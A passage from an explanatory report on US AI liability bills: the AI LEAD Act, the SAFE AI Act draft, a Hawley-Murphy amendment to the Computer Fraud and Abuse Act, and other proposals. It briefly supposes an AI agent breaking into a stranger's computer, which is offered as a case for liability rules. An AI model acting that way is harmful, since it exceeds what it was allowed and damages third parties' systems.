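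A claimant alleging careless design would generally have to show that there was a reasonable alternative, such as the safer checkpoint. A court could infer a defect without identifying it if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and the accident didn't result solely from something else. The developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. The app maker's fine-tuning might not count as a substantial modification, because the definition excludes changes that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated.

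The deployer could usually leave the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer would take its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The bill would also forbid contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, so the twelve-month fee cap might be unenforceable.

The bill roughly follows the idea that liability should fall on whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but it leaves a gap for ordinary carelessness. A clinic that tells doctors not to check the app's summaries hasn't modified the app or intentionally misused it, so it could ask the court to dismiss the federal claim. The clinic might still be liable under state negligence law, because the bill replaces state law only where the two conflict. The wording on shared fault is also confusing, because it makes each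 company "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the loss it caused, although joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss.

Hawley and Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as referred to the Judiciary Committee.

#### The SAFE AI Act draft

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced a plan for AI safety legislation on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the draft followed about two weeks later. Its sponsors are Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

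Liability is only one part of this draft, which is better suited to an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer than to an app that fails to account for a known allergy. Its main advantage is combining liability with evaluators inside the companies. This addresses Ramakrishnan's concern about testing, which the AI LEAD Act mostly does not address.

#### The senators' proposal on hacking

Hawley said in late September 2026 that he planned another bill, which he announced on 1 October with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the bill, both developers and operators could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

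Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of making AI companies liable for "reckless" design. The test 葉 reports for developers, based on reasonable safeguards and what a company should have known, is closer to negligence. That would make civil claims easier, but imprisoning an executive for something they merely should have known is a much bigger step. It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it.

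Other efforts are less developed or narrower. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
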